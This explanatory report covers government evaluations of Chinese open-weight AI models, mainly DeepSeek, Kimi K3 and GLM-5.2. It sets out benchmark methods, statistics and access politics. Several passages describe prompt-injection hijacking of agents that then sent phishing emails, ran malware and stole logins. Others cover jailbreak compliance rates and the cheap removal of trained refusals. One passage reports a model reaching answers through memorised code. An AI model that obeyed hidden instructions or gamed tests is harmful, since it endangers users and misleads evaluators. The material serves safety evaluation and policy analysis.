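*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI set up the model for testing. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and loaded them onto its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version of the model, which seems to be the one Z.ai serves to customers. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published and got matching scores. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for mathematics, a prompt that Z.ai had written, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

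CAISI runs the model on its own servers, so no test questions or answers go to China. It can run as many tests as its budget allows, and the developer cannot watch the tests or cut off access.

But CAISI gets the weights no earlier than everyone else, so it cannot warn anybody before the release. It also cannot get a fault fixed in the copies people have already downloaded. Z.ai might correct the fault in its next model, but attackers could keep using the old one.

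CAISI also did not test the online services that Z.ai and DeepSeek offer their customers, and it warned that tests there might give different results, especially for safeguards. When it tested safeguards, it ran the American models with the filters their customers encounter but added no filters to the Chinese ones. This is a fair comparison for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, since it would get the model without filters, but it is much less informative for someone who uses Z.ai's website.

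For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their filters switched off. It left in place the refusals that both the American and Chinese models had learned in training. Anyone with the weights can remove those refusals, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the computing cost at a few thousand dollars. CAISI therefore treats its safeguard results for open-weight models as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse them.

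This kind of testing also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish weights. The committee noted reports that the Chinese government had considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it imposed such restrictions, CAISI would need permission from the developer and the Chinese government, much as UK AISI needs permission from their American counterparts.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

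CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to study frontier models from China. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 public and private benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, published the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

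The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Later that year CAISI published more detailed scores. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that the American institute had used in 2024, V3.1 scored 40%, far below GPT-5's 73.5% but closer to the 46.9% scored by Opus 4, another leading American model. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, all three scored between 89% and about 90%.

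The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. NIST's summary does not give the attacks' success rates.

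When CAISI also used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

In the political tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The tests used 190 questions, according to the trade site iHLS. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Most of the model's answers therefore did not show this bias, even though the questions were chosen for their political sensitivity.

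Testing politics and security separately can miss interactions between them. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A programmer who never asked the model about politics might not suspect this.

CAISI found that one American model performed similarly to V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. But downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

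### Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published an evaluation of it on 12 December. CAISI considered the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models.

K2 Thinking's scores are somewhat better than this description suggests. On one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, it scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%, though both scored 40% on Cybench. K2 Thinking also had the highest score of the seven models on one of the two mathematics tests, with 93.1% against GPT-5's 91.8%. It was clearly behind in software engineering, with 56.2% against 66.7% for Opus 4 and 63% for GPT-5.

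CAISI measured political content by asking questions in four languages and calculating what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. For K2 Thinking, the share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Anyone who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these figures can't be compared directly with its earlier DeepSeek figures.

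Just Security claims that CAISI has found this alignment with the party growing stronger with every new Chinese model, in English, Mandarin and other languages. The K2 Thinking results don't support this well, because in Chinese the model was about as censored as R1-0528, which DeepSeek had released several months earlier. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no political tests.

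Few people seemed to be using K2 Thinking, which had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. But downloads are a poor measure of use because, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, someone can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. The committee's joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy. It requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

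### DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. Its main finding was that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI (2026) placed it close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.

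The table shows most of CAISI's scores. CAISI also ran two more mathematics tests, with similar results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software, private test (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
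| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 almost matched the American models in mathematics and science but was far behind GPT-5.5 in hacking, abstract reasoning and the private software test. DeepSeek's report did not include those three tests. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about which tests to count, but CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result when it ran GPQA-Diamond.

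### How CAISI calculates the eight months

CAISI combines the tests using an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. To compare them fairly, an examiner needs to know how hard each question was, but the main evidence for that is which students got it right. Item response theory therefore estimates ability and difficulty together, by finding the values that best explain which students answered which questions correctly.

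CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. In the simplest version of the theory, which CAISI uses, each model has a single ability θ and each task a single difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing it, are e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI converts the result to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

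A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model rated 200 points higher has odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance. On an easier task that the weaker model solves 90% of the time, the same lead raises the chance only to about 97%. Most of the questions on the mathematics tests have become easy for all the models, which is one reason those tests barely separate them.

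GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The difference on a whole benchmark is usually smaller, because benchmarks include tasks that both models can solve and tasks that neither can.

This method can compare models that were not given exactly the same tests, so CAISI could use older results as well as new ones. CAISI fitted the scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. It also used the method to estimate V4's hacking score, because it had run only part of that test.

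CAISI converts points to months by finding when an American model first reached about the same ability. V4's score was close to GPT-5's, so its lag was GPT-5's age at the time. CAISI also drew trend lines through the best models from each country and found that the American line tends to lead by roughly eight months.

CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for V4. The American frontier had risen by around 460 points in about eight months, from GPT-5's level to GPT-5.5's, or nearly 60 points a month, so that error changes the lag by only about half a month. The choice of tests affects the lag much more, and the margin of error doesn't cover it.

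The method also gives each model a single ability score, although models can be good at one subject and poor at another. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. The four-month gap is more relevant to a government worried about cyberattacks.

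Jiang, Kwon and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) that AI tests differ from the exams for which statisticians built the usual tools. An exam may have thousands of candidates, while an AI benchmark typically has few models and many tasks. The models' abilities may also fall into clusters instead of spreading out evenly. These differences are a reason for caution about CAISI's scale, which is based on 35 models, but they don't show that the eight-month figure is wrong.

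### Private tests and public rankings

Outsiders cannot check CAISI's private benchmarks. In PortBench, for example, a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language, and only CAISI has the tasks. But if CAISI published them, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would be a less reliable measure of ability.

Memorisation makes test results harder to interpret. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests that the security company Irregular ran on Z.ai's next model. Memorised public code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Recalling such code might still help an attacker whose target has a well-known flaw, but it is weak evidence that the model could break into an unfamiliar system.

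DeepSeek's V4 scored 74% on the public software test and 44% on the private one, PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored similarly, with 73% and 41%. V4's lower private score is therefore more likely to reflect PortBench being harder and separating strong models from weaker ones more clearly than DeepSeek having trained on the answers to public tests. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI later described as public, so its weak results were not limited to private tests.

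CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which answers the suspicion that it picked the tests on which DeepSeek did badly. The benchmarks may still have been a poor choice, and DeepSeek could reasonably argue that customers care more about the tasks in its own report.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while the public index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. In its written findings, CAISI says only that the gap is usually about eight months, not that it is widening. The two charts use different sets of tests, so both could be accurate. The disagreement makes the trend doubtful, but it is not strong evidence against CAISI's estimate of the gap in May 2026.

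Independent testing of GLM-5.2 supports CAISI's results on hacking. UK AISI used its own tasks and also found the model similar to Opus 4.6 on tests of single skills. On its cyber ranges, which test attacks that take many steps, GLM-5.2 was closer to the older Opus 4.5. From these results, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

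The lag may have shortened again since then. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee said it was no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in hacking. It cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. A five-month lag is only slightly shorter, and the greater change is that anyone could download GLM-5.3, whereas Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

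### Which model is cheaper

CAISI's cost comparisons depend heavily on which models it compares. In September 2025 it compared DeepSeek's best model with GPT-5 mini, which is smaller and cheaper than OpenAI's flagship. iHLS notes that CAISI matched the models by performance, not size. This is sensible for a customer who doesn't care how large the model is.

In 2026 CAISI published its rule for choosing the comparison model. The rule excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time the result favoured DeepSeek, as V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

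That range is wide partly because the two companies price their models differently. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for V4, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a million tokens of new documents and writing a 100,000-token answer would cost about $2.09 with V4 and $1.20 with GPT-5.4 mini. But DeepSeek charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price for text the model had recently processed, so an agent that rereads the same record at every step could be cheaper to run on V4.

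CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, although customers also pay for failed attempts. It used the prices of the companies' own online services, but a business that ran V4 on its own computers to keep its data out of China would have different costs.

### Measuring rivals while promoting American AI

CAISI has to assess foreign models accurately and also help the United States win the competition with them. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main government contact for AI testing and as part of NIST's effort to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI compares foreign models with those of the same companies that voluntarily give it early access to their new models.

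Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the 2025 evaluation showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the official term "adversary AI". The evidence did not support everything Lutnick said. A business could reduce some of the risks CAISI had found by running DeepSeek's model on its own servers, and gpt-oss would have scored below V3.1 on several of the same tests.

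CAISI has published results that help Chinese companies, although The Decoder suggested that it probably had a political agenda. V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests. GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly available hijacking attack that CAISI hid in emails, calendar entries and documents. When CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

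The safeguard results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on browser software and stated no criminal purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. These reports are more balanced than Lutnick's summary of the first one, and their figures deserve more trust than the political statements that accompanied it.

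Political control can also affect when results come out. According to the Just Security article, written by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, the center tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI's first public report on DeepSeek came about eight months after R1. In the meantime, businesses were adopting the model without the government's findings.

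This account comes from one person, who favours both restrictions on Chinese models and a larger budget for CAISI. But later evaluations make it plausible that testing was not the main cause of the delay. The K2 Thinking results came out 36 days after the model, and CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so at least nine days passed between the end of the tests and publication.

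By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported that critics feared political leaders could change or withhold the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might increase the center's funding, then $10 million a year.

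The Associated Press also reported that Congress had begun asking in August why the center no longer published its test reports. The center had not stopped completely, as it published its GLM-5.3 assessment in September. But its known reports from that summer, on GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, all concern Chinese models. Publishing the faults of foreign models but not those of American ones could mislead the public even if every published figure is correct.

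Just Security proposes that the United States and its allies regularly assess Chinese models together, which would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the findings as American protectionism. Britain has no leading AI company to protect from DeepSeek or Z.ai, but it relies on American goodwill for early access to American models, so China might not accept it as a neutral judge either.

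## The joint US–UK test of Kimi K3 in July 2026

CAISI usually tests a Chinese model after its developer publishes the weights, but it tested Kimi K3 before they were published. Moonshot AI made the model available as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published joint results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

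Moonshot's customers had already been using Kimi K3 for a week when the test took place, so it was not strictly a pre-release test. But it came before Moonshot published the weights, which is irreversible. It is therefore the closest known case to a pre-release test of a rival country's model. According to Just Security, it was also UK AISI's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model.

The two governments had reason to test Kimi K3 quickly. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot described it as the first open-weight model to approach 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3's performance comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. If Kimi K3 was equally good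 at hacking, anyone would soon be able to download a model with that ability.

### How the institutes reached the model

The institutes did not say how they got access to Kimi K3, or whether Moonshot knew about the tests or agreed to them. Their only hint was that they ran a "selective set" of hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

The testers most likely sent queries to an online service, as a customer would. In a separate study that month, UK AISI wrote that it intended to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public, so it presumably did not have them yet. Testing through the service would not have required Moonshot's consent, and there is no sign that Moonshot gave it. On 22 July, the day before the results came out, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi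 K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot had little reason to help American testers that week. It may have noticed long simulated attacks in its traffic without knowing who was running them.

The "hosting setup" could have limited the tests because whoever runs a model can read everything testers send to it. UK AISI keeps some of its hacking tasks private, and it avoided the developers' own services when it tested other open-weight models that summer. This can't be the whole explanation, since the institutes did run Kimi K3 on UK AISI's own cyber range. Capacity may also have been a problem, since ten attempts at the range can use up to a billion tokens. In *On Kimi K3*, a commentary from that month, thezvi called access to the model "spotty" and said the model was slow and used a lot of tokens.

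The US and UK institutes had results seven days after Kimi K3's launch, whereas CAISI had needed 22 days for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. However, the two institutes ran far fewer tests on Kimi K3 and published nothing on its knowledge of biology or its political bias.

### The results

Unlike in 2024, the institutes published every result under both names, without saying which of them had run which test. One of their two main tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, which runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack. It earns credit for intermediate stages, such as making the program crash or reading and changing its memory. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

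The other test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the range | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Range completed | 1 of 10 attempts | none reported | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

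The American figures are averages, except in the last row, which covers the two best models. Shen (2026) reports the 76% in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the models were unnamed.

Kimi K3 was clearly behind on ExploitBench. It earned its 32% entirely from intermediate stages and never produced a complete attack. But ExploitBench measures only one skill, on one well-protected piece of software, and the model is given the flaw's location. CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on its overall hacking scale, which combines results from many tests using item response theory. CAISI gave this estimate a wider margin of error than the others because it was based only on ExploitBench.

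TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps of the 32-step range take longer and need more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore done less than half the work. Kimi K3's average also includes the attempt that reached step 32, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15.

UK AISI had earlier measured an average of 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about five months before Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on this range.

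### What ten attempts can support

One success in ten suggests a 10% success rate, but the true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The simplest formula for it works badly with so few attempts. Here it gives −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative rates.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It takes each possible true rate in turn and asks whether the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors of it. If the true rate were 40%, for example, the standard error over ten attempts would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or about 15.5 percentage points. The observed 10% is 30 points away, or 1.94 standard errors, so 40% is only just compatible with the result. In general, for an observed share p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, the limits are

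[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

This gives the following intervals for the range:

| Completed attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3) | 2–40% |
| 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

Kimi K3's interval overlaps the one for six successes and just touches the one for seven, but overlap does not prove that two models are equally good. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable models would show a gap at least as large as one success versus six about 6% of the time, and one versus seven about 2% of the time. The institutes singled out the best of several American models, which makes the evidence slightly weaker. Based on the completions alone, Kimi K3 was probably worse, but how much worse is largely unclear.

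ExploitBench gives much firmer evidence. The same formula produces widely separated intervals of 0–9% for no successes in 41 tasks and 34–64% for 20 successes.

The uncertainty about Kimi K3's success rate matters more to a potential victim than its rank, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 18% at the low end of the interval and over 99% at the high end. Repeated attempts on a real network would be more likely to set off alarms, which the test range doesn't have. The institutes concluded from the one successful attempt that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

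### American models without their filters

The institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, such as the filters that block hacking requests, to measure the most they could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Refusals therefore probably account for little of the gap, and the comparison is a reasonable measure of ability.

The comparison is a poor measure of what an attacker could use, because the public versions of the American models had their filters on. In July a criminal with an ordinary account might have got further with Kimi K3 than with a much stronger American model that blocked the request. Once the weights were released, that criminal could also have trained Kimi K3 further on hacking. Shen presented the results as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. The results weaken the claim that those models had caught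 up, but officials had other worries too.

If the institutes used Moonshot's online service, the finding about safeguards is also more damaging than CAISI's earlier findings about Chinese models, because any filters Moonshot had would have been in place. CAISI had run the earlier models on its own servers, without the developers' filters.

### UK AISI's study of open-weight models

UK AISI's estimate that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a broader comparison the institute had just published.

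The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones for specialists with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months at all four levels of difficulty, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which accounts for the upper figure of seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models of its time at hacking.

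UK AISI gave less weight to the ranges because it has fewer of them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) took the larger gap as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well. Clark is a founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, but UK AISI's data are consistent with his reading.

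The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Low prices make repeated attempts more practical, so a model that rarely succeeds may still be useful to an attacker.

UK AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not show how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, gave an early sign when it finished the range once, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

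### What a few days' warning can achieve

The results came four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. That would have been enough time for Moonshot to postpone the release, but hardly enough to retrain the model. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards had taken months and depended on weekly meetings with the company. Nobody has reported any such contact with Moonshot, and neither the US nor the UK government could have ordered it to wait. The Chinese government might have been able to, if the testers had had a way to reach it and it had believed them.

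Four days is also too short for most organisations to repair their systems. A government could warn a few operators of critical services, or ask large cloud companies to delay offering the model. Cloud companies matter because few criminals own computers that can run a model as big as Kimi K3. The weights of its successor, which is the same size, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Most criminals would therefore have to rent computers or use somebody else's service, though this would not hold back a state.

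The results did not justify emergency measures. They meant that the abilities of the best American models would probably not become freely available on 27 July. Defenders had already had a longer warning from the spring tests of closed models, and the Kimi K3 results helped them judge how much of that time was left.

Moonshot had published the weights by August. According to Just Security, the licence requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, but it still covered only the selective set of tests. UK AISI had promised to test Kimi K3 in the same way as the other open-weight models, but by late October it had not listed such a test among its publications.

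### The Chinese response

Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government is known to have responded to the hacking results, but both responded to the accusation of distillation. Moonshot denied it and credited changes to the model's architecture, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*, which relays a Reuters report. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of AI "hegemony" and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. The assessment came one day after the White House's accusation, so it is unlikely to have looked neutral in Beijing, even though a British institute took part.

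In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training, because it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, and a similar version without this precaution scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot is not known to have mentioned the July assessment as a reason. Further training may be able to undo the precaution. UK AISI reported the same month that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that further training could reverse the effect.

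China had also just proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether these controls would cover the published weights of a general-purpose model that can do both.

Even with the precaution, K3.1 Pro appears to be far better at hacking than its predecessor. *Closing in on Mythos 5*, by Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, puts the new model only a few points below Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark. Moonshot reported a score of 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the average the institutes had measured for the leading American models in July, though the results may not be directly comparable because Moonshot ran its own test. American models had also improved since then, and Moonshot lists GPT-6 Astra at 100% in the same table.

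Moonshot again opened the model to users before it published the weights. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and released the weights on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures in the meantime. The institutes had 12 days to repeat what they had done in July, but neither is known to have published a test.

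## China's request to use an American model, and the refusal

American and British testers could try Kimi K3 in July 2026 because Moonshot was already selling access to it. The Chinese government could not buy access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic limited the model to the US government, about 40 selected organisations and testing by UK AISI. That April, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access, and the company refused. No other such request from the Chinese side is publicly documented.

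### What the representative asked for

The representative approached Anthropic's staff at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The New York Times reported the conversation in May, days before President Trump visited Beijing, and news sites in several countries relayed its report. Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026) says the representative asked Anthropic executives to give the Chinese government access to Mythos Preview. Highload's *Китай хотів отримати доступ до Claude Mythos* says the company categorically refused.

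Neither Exame nor Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic* gives a purpose for the access or mentions safety testing. They also do not specify which Chinese agency would have used the model, for how long, or with what safeguards.

The Chinese government had made no formal request, according to Ámbito's article, although the headline attributes the attempt to China. American officials inferred that the message probably had official backing. Officials on the White House National Security Council took the message as a sign that Beijing would try various routes to get advanced American technology.

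The inference that the Chinese government sent her is reasonable. As Highload points out, governments traditionally use informal meetings between analysts and business people to try out an idea before raising it officially. A refusal in Singapore did Beijing little harm. But a think tank employee can ask on her own initiative, and no official has published evidence that she had instructions. Chinese officials were complaining about the lack of access by August, so the government evidently wanted access by then, but this doesn't show that it sent her in April.

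The refusal fitted Anthropic's existing policy. In 2025 the company had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, wherever they operated, citing American national security. Even if Anthropic had wanted to agree, it would probably have needed the US government's clearance, as it did for the European Commission.

### Using the model and testing it

A Chinese power company that wanted to defend itself with Mythos would have the model read the software that controls its network, look for flaws and suggest repairs. The company would need the model for months, because its software keeps changing and each new version may contain new flaws. A safety test on prepared tasks, such as the one UK AISI ran that April, takes days or weeks and does not repair any software.

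The Chinese arguments that have become public are about defence. According to Ámbito, officials and analysts in China argued that the country needed the newest models to protect its critical infrastructure and find flaws in sensitive systems. In August, Chinese officials were asking why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg in *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times). The vague phrase "normal purposes" suggests ordinary use more than testing. China therefore seems to have wanted access like that of ENISA, the EU agency that used an OpenAI model to check code, rather than that of UK AISI.

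Defensive use would have created a problem for China too. Unless Anthropic handed over the weights, the model would have run on computers outside Chinese control, and an American company would have received the code of sensitive Chinese systems along with a list of their flaws. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, linked China's concern about Anthropic to American AI companies' ability to collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. By July Alibaba had barred its employees from using Claude because it feared surveillance, according to heise online's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*. A test with invented tasks would have revealed much less about real Chinese networks.

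### The case for giving China access

China's infrastructure was exposed to Mythos, which the American government could examine but the Chinese government could not. Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the model could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests, according to two sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. This worry was reasonable, because UK AISI found that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended networks, and a country of China's size presumably has many of them.

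China could also have complained of unequal treatment. In the same month, CAISI was testing DeepSeek V4 Pro from its published weights without asking anyone. Anthropic could answer that DeepSeek had chosen to publish its weights and that this did not obligate any other company. Even so, the US government could study China's best open models in depth, while the Chinese government had no legitimate way to query Mythos.

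It is less clear that China needed access to defend itself. The organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were using Mythos to repair their own software. When a large American company fixes a flaw in a widely used program, its Chinese customers can usually install the same update. Those updates don't fix software made in China and used only there. Access would therefore have helped most with this domestic software, which Beijing would be least willing to show an American company.

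China also did not need access to learn roughly what Mythos could do, because UK AISI published its results. Chinese officials might reasonably have doubted figures from a close American ally, but they could have assumed that an ally had little reason to exaggerate the danger of an American product.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued that China should develop its own equivalent of Mythos. His company is a major supplier to Chinese government and business customers and might profit from such a project. Still, a Chinese model would let the country's agencies check sensitive code without sending it abroad.

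### The case for refusing

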